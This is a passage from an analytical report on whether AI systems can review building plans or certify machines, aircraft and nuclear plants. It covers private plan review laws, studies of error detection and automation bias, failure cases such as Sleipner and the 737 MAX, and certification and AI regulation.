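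These conditions replace the city's reviewer with somebody equally qualified, but they change who bears the risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2418* (2026), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, noted that it moved much of the responsibility for safety from the city to the applicant and the private reviewer, even though the city still issued the permit.

Florida gives private reviewers more power. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-63* (2026) lets owners hire one at any time, whether or not the city is slow. The building official generally may not review the plans again for compliance with the building code. The reviewer can't check a design by their own firm, but the owner chooses and pays them, which gives them some reason to be lenient. The law excludes the state's separate fire prevention code from this arrangement, but the building code has its own chapters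 on exits and fire-resistant construction, so a private reviewer still makes many life-safety decisions.

Florida also lets private reviewers use automated plan review for work in a single trade, such as plumbing, rewiring or solar panels. A licensed or certified person must still swear that they reviewed the plans and that the plans comply. If software did the reviewing, it is less clear that the person can swear to the first part. They could probably do so honestly if they studied the software's results and checked the doubtful ones, but signing whatever the software passes is only nominal approval.

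### Approval by default

Some of these laws also treat a missed deadline as approval. In Florida, a permit counts as approved if the private reviewer is an engineer or architect who seals the sworn statement and the official sends no specific written objection within 10 business days. A similar rule covers the certificate of occupancy, with a deadline of 10 business days, or two for one- and two-family homes. California's AB 671 also treats a missed deadline as approval for certified restaurant plans. AB 2418 sets a deadline for the city too, but the clause doesn't approve the permit if the city misses it.

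It seems inconsistent for a state to accept approval by default but forbid approval by AI. Approval by default lets plans go ahead even if nobody at the building department has looked at them, and an AI check would surely be better than none.

Defenders of approval by default usually point out that a licensed designer has still sealed the plans. The department no longer checks the design, but a named professional is accountable for it. In Florida and under AB 671, a professional has also sworn that the plans comply. If an AI both designed and approved a building, no professional would be accountable for the design or have sworn that it complies.

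This is a good reason to require a licensed designer, but it doesn't explain why a missed deadline may replace the department's reviewer while software may not, since the designer's seal is on the plans in both cases. The reason also fails where plans need no seal, as with some detached houses in Seattle. If software approved those plans, a licensed professional might never have looked at them.

A better explanation is that approval by default pressures officials to act in time. They can prevent it by reviewing plans before the deadline, so it should stay fairly rare, whereas a department that let AI approve plans would presumably use the AI every day. Designers might also take less care if they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

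The software can still be useful when a deadline is about to pass. A state could require an automated check of any plan that nobody has reviewed, and pause the deadline if the plan fails a life-safety check, until a person has looked at it. The software could delay a permit but not grant one. In Seattle's trial, CivCheck raised about 24 unnecessary flags on 57 applications, so officials would face roughly two false alarms for every five plans, and fewer if the state limited the check to life-safety items.

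## Does a human approver catch the errors?

Reserving approval for a human makes buildings safer only if the human catches errors that would otherwise end up in the building. Engineers have studied their mistakes since the 1970s, mostly by working backwards from failures. In the best-known study, Matousek and Schneider (1976) examined 800 failures from insurance company files. Love et al. (2011) cite it for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 percent of structural failures. According to Terwel, Boot and Nelisse in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Matousek and Schneider also concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the failures. Schneider later estimated that the next person in the process could have caught 32 percent of the errors by reading the documents carefully, that extra checks could have caught another 55 percent, and that the remaining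 13 percent were practically undetectable.

These estimates rely on hindsight. Once investigators know which connection broke, it is easy to believe that a check would have found it. The high share of human error is also less informative than it seems. In *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) found figures from 60 to 90 percent across many studies, but they think investigators often stop once they find someone's mistake. They may never ask why that person had no time or budget for checking.

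Still, checking matters because little else protects a building from a gross error. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006) points out that design standards allow for rounding and for most of the simplifications in an engineer's model, but not for human error. A safety factor of 1.4 may absorb a misread dimension, though it isn't intended for that purpose.

It is hard to learn from failure records how often checking works. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected reports of 275 errors from engineers and government agencies in North America. About three-quarters of the errors came to light when the structure collapsed (39 cases) or cracked, leaked, sagged or showed other distress (172 cases). By contrast, 84 percent of the 189 reports to a confidential Dutch system involved no damage, because somebody had noticed the mistake in time. But nearly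 70 percent of those reports came from local building control officers, who naturally reported what they had caught. Neither source can be used to work out what share of all errors checkers find.

### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can measure error detection directly by planting errors and counting how many a checker finds. *Human error in structural reliability IV* (Stewart and Melchers, 1985) reports an experiment of this kind. Stewart and Melchers gave practising structural engineers a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, containing several planted errors, and compared detection with the size of each error and the time the engineer spent. The mathematical models of checking then in use were too simple to fit the results.

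*Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) extended the work to three kinds of check. Practising engineers supplied the data on detailed independent checks and quick overview checks. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates who reassessed their own exam answers, so it may be weak evidence about experienced designers.

A later study, *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992), suggests which errors people catch in their own work. It broke the design of a concrete beam into 11 small tasks, such as looking up a value or doing a three-step calculation. The error rates came from surveys, partly of students, and were mostly between 1 and 8 percent per task. The simulated designer went back over earlier tasks whenever a result looked unreasonable.

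| Type of error | Errors per 100 beams before self-correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| Reading a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Choosing bars from a ranked table | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 28.5 | 7.6 |

Self-correction removed 87 percent of the calculation errors but only 30 percent of the table look-up errors. A value read from the next row of a table produces a plausible beam, unlike a slipped decimal point, which produces an absurd one. AI models now make few calculation errors, so the errors that reach an approver are likely to be plausible, such as a beam spacing of 3 m instead of 4 m.

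Simulations suggest that a second person's check can make failures much less likely. *Error control in member design* modelled the design of a steel rafter and found that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. Ren and colleagues describe another simulation, in which adding normal supervision to self-checking made failure about 2.4 times less likely. These results depend on the models' assumptions, including how often two checkers miss the same errors.

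Experiments on spreadsheets show that different people can miss many of the same errors. Panko suggested in 1996 that people may be worse at finding errors in their own spreadsheets than in other people's, which is a reason to have a second person check. In a later experiment by Panko, students working alone found 63 percent of the planted errors and groups of three found 83 percent. If three people each missed 37 percent independently, all three would miss only about 5 percent (0.37³). The groups missed 17 percent, so some errors were hard for everybody.

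### Hartford, 1978

Early on January 18, 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow onto the arena floor, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game there. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and its engineers had relied on a computer analysis that was advanced for its time.

The analysis treated the bars at the top of the grid as braced at their midpoints. In the real roof, many of those braces did little to stop the bars from bowing sideways, so some bars were in effect twice as long as the engineers had assumed. A slender bar that is twice as long buckles at a quarter of the load.

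People had a chance to notice the error during construction, when the roof sagged about twice as much as the computer model had predicted. The engineers trusted the model over this independent measurement and replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected.

### Sleipner A, 1991

On August 23, 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while the crew was lowering it into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the loss came to roughly $700 million. A wall between the base's hollow cells had failed where it joined the adjacent walls. The designers had used a finite element model with badly shaped elements at those joints. The model underestimated the shear force there by about 47 percent, so they made the walls too thin and gave them too little reinforcement.

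A rough hand calculation could have exposed the error. At a depth of 65 m, water presses on a wall with about 650 kN per square metre. A strip of wall 1 m high that spans about 4.4 m between corners therefore carries 650 × 4.4 = 2,860 kN, and each end has to resist half of that, or 1,430 kN. A model that was 47 percent too low would have given about 760 kN, so an engineer who had done the sum would have seen that nearly half the load was missing.

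### Japan, 2005

Japan's scandal involved fraud rather than a mistake. In November 2005 the government announced that Hidetsugu Aneha, a licensed architect, had falsified earthquake calculations for apartment blocks and hotels. Investigators eventually linked him to about 100 buildings, some of which might have collapsed in a strong earthquake. He had sometimes run a government-approved program twice, once with the proper earthquake load and once with a reduced one, and combined pages from the two printouts. Both private inspection companies and local governments had approved designs like these. Their reviewers had hundreds of pages of official-looking output and generally did not rerun the calculations.

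A revised building law that took effect in June 2007 required a second review by structural specialists for larger buildings, such as concrete ones taller than 20 m. It also extended the normal approval deadline from 21 days to 35, or 70 in difficult cases. If a designer had used a certified program, reviewers could rerun it with the designer's data. Rerunning the program is a good defence against forged printouts, but it would not have helped at Sleipner, because the second run uses the same assumptions as the first.

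The law also disrupted homebuilding, because too few specialists were ready and the rules were unclear. In September 2007, housing starts were 44 percent lower than a year earlier. They recovered later, which means much of the drop came from introducing the law too quickly.

These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they can't show how often people catch wrong computer output. But they show that qualified people can approve wrong output for different reasons. The Hartford engineers explained away a warning, the Sleipner designers had no second estimate to compare with the computer's, and the Japanese reviewers checked documents rather than buildings.

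### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose 10 percent of designs contain a serious error, and an AI checker and a human approver each miss 20 percent of those errors. If their misses are independent, the share of designs that go ahead with a serious error is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent. But if the human misses 80 percent of the errors the AI missed, the share is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 1.6 percent.

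| Out of 1,000 designs | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the AI misses | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the human also misses | 4 | 16 |
| Errors the human would miss working alone | 20 | 20 |

In the overlapping case, the approver could miss 16 of the 20 errors the AI missed and only 4 of the other 80, which is still 20 out of 100. A city that tested the AI and the approver separately would therefore get the same two scores in both cases. It has to test them together to find out that one arrangement lets through four times as many dangerous designs.

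The approver's value also depends on who else is checking. The AI's check alone reduces the number of errors that get through from 100 to 20. If the approver tends to miss the same errors as the AI, she reduces it only from 20 to 16. Catching those four may still justify her salary if one is in the design of a walkway over a crowded lobby, but she is a much weaker safeguard than she would be if her misses were independent of the AI's.

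The calculation assumes that an error is fixed if either the human or the AI finds it. If the human can dismiss the AI's objections, some of the 80 errors it caught will go unfixed. Wrongly dismissing 5 percent of them would add four errors, which doubles the total in the independent case. In Seattle's trial, about a quarter of CivCheck's mistakes were unnecessary flags, and reviewers who see many of these may get used to dismissing flags.

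Replacing the human approver with a second AI doesn't avoid overlapping errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

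### Automation bias

Misses can overlap because some errors are hard for everyone, as with Panko's groups, or because the human has seen the AI's answer. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) provides an example of the second effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid, although the gauges showed both groups the same information.

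Experienced approvers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

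Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received advice without the errors.

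The experiments on doctors reading unfamiliar cases probably overstate the risk that an engineer will miss an error in a calculation, because an engineer can often redo the calculation, while a radiologist can only judge an image by eye. They seem a better guide to tasks such as reading a drawing or deciding whether an exit route is clear.

Automation bias may also get worse as AI improves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. An approver who has seen 300 sound designs in a row is in much the same position. A better AI will usually still make the whole process safer, but the approver is likely to account for a smaller share of that safety.

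### Twelve minutes each

An approver with 40 designs to get through in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, without breaks. One of the oldest models of checking, which Ren and colleagues trace to Kupfer and Rackwitz, shows what this might do. In that model, the chance of finding an error grows with time but with diminishing returns:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the time spent and T depends on the difficulty of the work. If an engineer finds 80 percent of serious errors in four hours, T is about 2.5 hours. In 12 minutes, she would find 1 − e^(−0.2/2.5), or roughly 8 percent of them. Of the 20 errors the AI missed, she would catch one or two.

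Stewart and Melchers planted errors and found that real checking is more complicated than such formulas. An expert may spot the worst errors in the first few minutes. But the formula still shows the staffing problem. Forty four-hour reviews take 160 hours, a day's work for 20 engineers, and an employer that buys an AI to save labour will not want to hire them.

The AI could shorten each review by flagging the parts that need attention, as Kassabian and Lim propose. This saves time in finding errors that the AI has flagged as possible. But the approver will then spend less time on the unflagged parts, which is where any errors the AI missed will be.

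Paying for an independent reviewer doesn't guarantee a thorough review. In 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction in Miami collapsed and killed six people. A separate engineering firm had reviewed its design, but federal investigators found that the firm had only checked how the bridge would hold up once finished, not during the stages of construction. The firm had agreed to a smaller fee and a shorter schedule than it first proposed.

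### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice, and that the policies can do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that it could not defend on its own merits because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes, and that human takes the blame when one gets through.

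Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

This criticism applies well to the approver with 12 minutes per design, but less well to structural engineering in general. Green was mainly concerned with decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where an official cannot work out the right answer at the time. An engineer can calculate whether a beam is strong enough. Existing building departments might also fail Green's test, since few have measured how many violations their own reviewers miss. If a city had to prove that its plan examiners catch violations before relying on them, it might have to stop issuing permits.

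Asking for evidence is still reasonable when a city wants to replace a careful process with a quicker one. If a city proposes to have AI draft approvals and an official sign them, it could first test the AI and the official together on old plans with known violations.

### When a second look does help

The evidence on human and AI teams is more mixed than the automation-bias experiments suggest. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

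An approver is therefore most useful on questions where she knows something the AI doesn't. She may have visited the site, or remember that the developer mentioned a roof garden. She adds least by repeating a calculation that software does more reliably. But most of the experiments let people overrule the AI in either direction. An approver who can only refuse a design can't make a dangerous one go ahead, so her bad judgements may delay a project but don't make it less safe.

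Breast cancer screening shows that using AI to decide how much human review each case gets can work on a large scale. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read nearly all of them. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44 percent less reading work. Later results from 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

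Missed errors are harder to discover in engineering than in that programme. A missed cancer usually shows up within a few years, so the hospital learns how well its system works, whereas an undersized beam may stand for decades without anyone noticing.

### Making the check more independent

Several practices can make the human less likely to miss the same errors as the AI. The simplest is for the approver to write down her own rough answer before she sees the AI's. At Sleipner, one line of arithmetic would have been enough. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first. These reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing an explanation, but people disliked them. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to commit to an answer first agreed with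 the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This seems acceptable for approvals, since losing an hour to an unnecessary disagreement is better than approving an error that may cause a collapse.

A second engineer can also build a separate model from the original drawings and site data. But people who work separately still make the same mistakes more often than people expect. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

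Checklists help with omissions. According to Tawresey (2007), in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, they turned up as many additional errors as people had found the first time. Tawresey also calls peer review a powerful tool. But both usually come after the design is finished, when changes cost more.

A supervisor can add errors to real work, known as seeded errors, to see whether the reviewer finds them. Airport security services do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. This makes the rare target less rare, and Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards. Seeding also measures the detection rate, although a precise estimate takes many planted errors. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.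 Someone also has to remove every planted error before construction, which requires a reliable record that the reviewer can't see.

An approver's refusal rate is easy to collect and can help show whether she is checking the designs. If 2 percent of the designs that reach her contain a serious error and she catches 80 percent of them, she should refuse about 1.6 percent. The chance that she refuses none in a day of 40 designs is 0.984⁴⁰, or 52 percent, so one day without a refusal is little evidence of a problem. The chance that she refuses none in 400 is about 0.2 percent. An approver with that record is either receiving better designs than assumed or not really checking them. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate less reliable, because she could meet the target by rejecting sound designs.

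### Where will the next reviewers come from?

All of these practices need a reviewer who can tell when an answer looks wrong. Engineers have usually learned this by doing the routine work that AI now does best. Prevatt (2026) argues in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* that judgement comes from following a problem from the first sketch through construction and seeing what happens when site conditions differ from the assumptions. If firms split the work into small tasks and automate them, the drawings may stay good for years while each engineer understands less. Arup's *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* describes a similar risk from existing software. Engineers who skip the simple early models and start with a detailed one may lose their feel for how a structure works and roughly how big its parts should be.

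*Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, by Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes, draws on interviews, surveys and journals from 17 early-career civil engineers in the United States. Several feared that colleagues would accept AI output without checking it. One preferred to work without AI because reviewing its output took just as long as doing the job. That engineer could compare the two only because they already knew how to do the job.

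Prevatt offers an argument rather than measurements, but evidence from other fields is consistent with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22 percent afterward. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

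Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers, most of them junior, learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked it to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code, which suggests that firms can protect learning without banning the tool.

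If giving junior engineering work to AI reduces the supply of good reviewers, licensing boards may notice late. Most US states require about four years of supervised experience for an engineering licence, and learning to review other people's work takes longer. A firm that gives its junior work to AI in 2026 might not run short of good reviewers until the late 2030s.

One remedy would be to have junior engineers make the independent estimate. Before anyone opens the AI's design, a junior engineer sizes the main members by hand, then explains every large difference between the two to the senior engineer who will seal the drawings. This gives the senior engineer an estimate that the AI has not influenced, and it gives the junior engineer practice. It also uses some of the hours the AI was supposed to save, so firms that compete on price may not do it unless clients or regulators insist.

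## What would it take for an AI to certify a machine, aircraft or nuclear plant?

A certifier who misses an error in a fire-alarm panel endangers every building with that model of panel, while an engineer who misses one in a building's drawings endangers a single building. People often confuse whether a product that contains AI can be certified with whether an AI may issue the certificate. In 2026 regulators are slowly starting to accept AI inside products, but they still expect people to issue the certificates.

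### Who certifies now

In Europe, the makers of most machines certify their own products. Under the Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026), which applies from January 20, 2027, the manufacturer assesses the machine, draws up a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. For some products, a notified body must do the assessment. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national governments have authorised to do this work. A manufacturer that follows the official standards for saws can certify a circular saw without a notified body. But a notified body must assess a sensor that stops the saw when a hand comes near if the sensor has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

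A notified body must be independent of the manufacturer, and its assessors' pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. It must also carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. However, the manufacturer is still its customer. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the EU for giving similar work on AI to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

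A public authority certifies each model of aircraft but leaves much of the checking to others. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate both the testing and the issuing of certificates to "a qualified private person". Large manufacturers have units of their own employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

Nuclear regulators keep more of the decision. In the United States, an officer of the applicant signs the application under oath, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to grant the licence.

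### What the 737 MAX showed about delegation

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed, but key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

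A congressional investigation found that Boeing had also kept a simulator test result from the FAA. In the 2012 test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

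So a delegate needs independence from the applicant, full information about the product, and the power to refuse without being punished. Congress tried to strengthen all three in 2020. The FAA now approves each member of these units, and a manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with their work. Congress kept delegation, however, and in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

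Whoever runs an AI certifier could undermine its independence, even though the AI has no career to protect. Suppose an AI wrongly passes a particular unsafe design 5 percent of the time, independently on each run. An applicant who submits the design 20 times has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one pass. The applicant therefore shouldn't control the AI, and someone should record every attempt.

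Complete information is harder to guarantee. An AI that received a file describing the original 0.6-degree version of MCAS might assess that version correctly and still certify a dangerous aeroplane. It would need access to the manufacturer's test results and design changes, including those the manufacturer would prefer to leave out.

An AI can easily have the power to refuse certification, because the certificate can depend on its approval. But the AI will sometimes refuse a safe product, so somebody must be able to overrule it. That person will face the same commercial pressure that Boeing's employees did.

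### The bar on AI decisions

Certification bodies answer to accreditation bodies, which check that they are competent. The British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, state in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) that final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system" under current accreditation frameworks.

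The bulletin creates no new requirements. UKAS and DAkkS base the ban on existing standards, some of which assign the certification decision to a competent person. Those standards would have to change before an AI could make the decision, however accurate it was.

AI may still do much of the work before the decision. A certification body must tell its accreditation body when it adopts AI, what the system does and how far it relies on the results. Greater reliance requires more validation and human oversight. Even translation can count as part of the assessment, because an AI translation of a technical file could change what the assessor believes about the product. Translating a routine email has no effect on the result.

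UKAS's earlier bulletin on the subject says that if an AI tool turns out to be faulty, the certification body should take it out of service and examine the effect on past results. If the tool had contributed to 5,000 certificates, the body might have to reopen many of them.

Certification companies seem to want a little more freedom. TIC Council, their trade association, calls keeping a human in the loop a core principle in its *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026), but defines this as requiring human "approval, input or supervision" at set points. Supervision alone could let an AI decide while a person watches. However, TIC Council wants stronger oversight of safety-critical decisions and responsibility to stay with the accredited organisation.

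Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that TÜV SÜD, a notified body for medical devices, uses an in-house AI system to check that files are complete and consistent. At the same conference, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt said that the law relies on "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". But he expects that manufacturers' and notified bodies' AIs may one day settle administrative matters between themselves and sign off simpler issues.

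### Safety functions and integrity levels

The maker of a product that contains AI faces a different obstacle, which is showing that the product is safe enough. The main international standard for control and protection systems is IEC 61508. NTNU (2024), a Norwegian university, gives the example of a pressure vessel with a sensor, a controller and a shutdown valve. The three parts together perform a safety function by closing the valve when the pressure gets too high.

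Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to the risk it has to reduce. At SIL 1, a function that is rarely needed may fail at most one time in 10 when called on. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000.

The 2010 edition of the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* points out. That entry concerns AI that corrects software faults, and a developer can use a technique that is "not recommended" if the assessor accepts the reasons. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) therefore overstates the restriction when it describes AI as previously forbidden in this field.

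The larger problem is evidence. Developers of conventional safety software write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code and tests. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no code to trace a requirement to. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes a gap between AI methods and conventional standards that developers will have to fill with other safety arguments. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls the verification of machine-learning parts of safety-critical systems an open question.

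One way around the gap is to let the AI run the equipment and use a simpler system to protect people from its mistakes. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) covers this use of AI, as well as AI inside a safety function and AI that helps to design one. Suppose an AI controls a boiler and lets the pressure rise too high once a year. If a conventional SIL 3 shut-off fails at most one time in 1,000, the boiler will exceed its pressure limit no more than once in 1,000 years on average. The assessor needs good evidence about the shut-off but only a rough upper limit on how often the AI makes mistakes.

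The third edition of IEC 61508 will cover AI more directly. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes. The standard will apply to class I, which developers can assess with existing methods, and to class II if developers also meet the requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. The companion may take longer, since ISO/IEC was still consulting on a committee draft of the specification's volume of examples in April 2026.

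### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) set out four levels for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Doesn't interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Decides |
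| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

EASA has extended its guidance up these levels one at a time. In June 2026, it opened a consultation on a draft that covers Level 3, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act.

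These levels describe AI in aviation operations, but EASA also considers AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If somebody independently verifies everything a tool produces, it may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it can be trusted for the task. If the organisation relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An AI's unchecked result could therefore eventually count as evidence for a certificate, although a person would still issue the certificate.

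### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| AI system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure, such as gas or electricity supply | December 2, 2027 |
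| Safety component in a product such as a lift, if EU law requires outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery | Equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028 |

The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component" to mean a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union explained that AI intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. But an AI that only saves fuel in a boiler could still count under the second half of the definition if its failure could burst the boiler.

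For machinery, a notified body must assess a self-evolving safety component from January 2027, but the detailed AI requirements may not apply until August 2028. During that gap of about 18 months, assessors will have to rely mostly on the regulation's general safety requirements, which do at least oblige manufacturers to consider how such a system may change over its life.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 therefore lets a safety component act without a person's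 approval as long as people can override it, which is sensible for a machine that has to stop within milliseconds.

The AI Act probably does little to regulate an AI certifier. A program that reads a manufacturer's files isn't a component of the machine, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention product certification. In Europe, the accreditation standards do more than the Act to keep humans in charge of certification decisions.

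### AI in nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry has started by using AI for paperwork. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced in late 2024 that it would install a search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The utility estimated that its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year looking for information in technical records. The tool finds and summarises documents and does not control the reactors.

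Drafting safety documents is more ambitious. In July 2025, Microsoft and the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports in licence applications. In early 2026, the department described a trial in which a tool from the start-up Everstar turned a safety analysis written for the department into a draft NRC application. The tool took about a day, compared with several weeks for a team of people.

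In both cases people were supposed to check and correct the drafts. The legal duties also stay with people, because the NRC requires information from applicants to be complete and accurate in all material respects, whoever or whatever wrote it. The commission still decides whether the plant provides adequate protection. In the United Kingdom, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for the nuclear regulator, mostly identified benefits inside plants, such as warning operators when safety systems may be under stress.

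Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that licensing is a process and not just a set of documents. Engineers who write a safety analysis have to think through how the plant could fail, and may find a hazard while doing so. If an AI writes it, they may get the document without doing that thinking. Khlaaf also worries that small errors could combine into serious ones.

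Developers answer that their tools compile existing analysis and that experts review the result. This is a fairly good answer for the Everstar trial, where engineers had already done the safety analysis and the AI rearranged it for another agency. It is weaker if the AI decides which accidents to analyse, because a reviewer can easily overlook an accident missing from the draft. Reviewers are also under time pressure. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applicants who can write faster will probably send the NRC more to read.

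### Thirty thousand approvals

A regulator that did want to let an AI certify would need evidence that it rarely approves something dangerous. Suppose the regulator will accept one dangerous approval in 10,000. If the true rate is p and the approvals are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous ones among n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires n to be about 3/p. The same formula gives the number of failure-free tests needed for each integrity level.

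| Highest acceptable failure rate | Equivalent integrity level | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | About 300,000 |

A single dangerous approval would raise the fourth figure to about 47,000. The calculation also requires knowing whether each approval was safe, and a weak part, such as an undersized beam, can go unnoticed for decades. If only a tenth of dangerous approvals come to light during the trial, the regulator needs 300,000 approvals instead of 30,000 to show the same level of safety.

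Machinery certifiers might together collect that many cases, but nuclear regulators never could, since fewer than 700 power reactors have ever operated. The AI would also have to stay the same while the cases were collected, but developers release new models every few months, and one model's record is only indirect evidence about the next.

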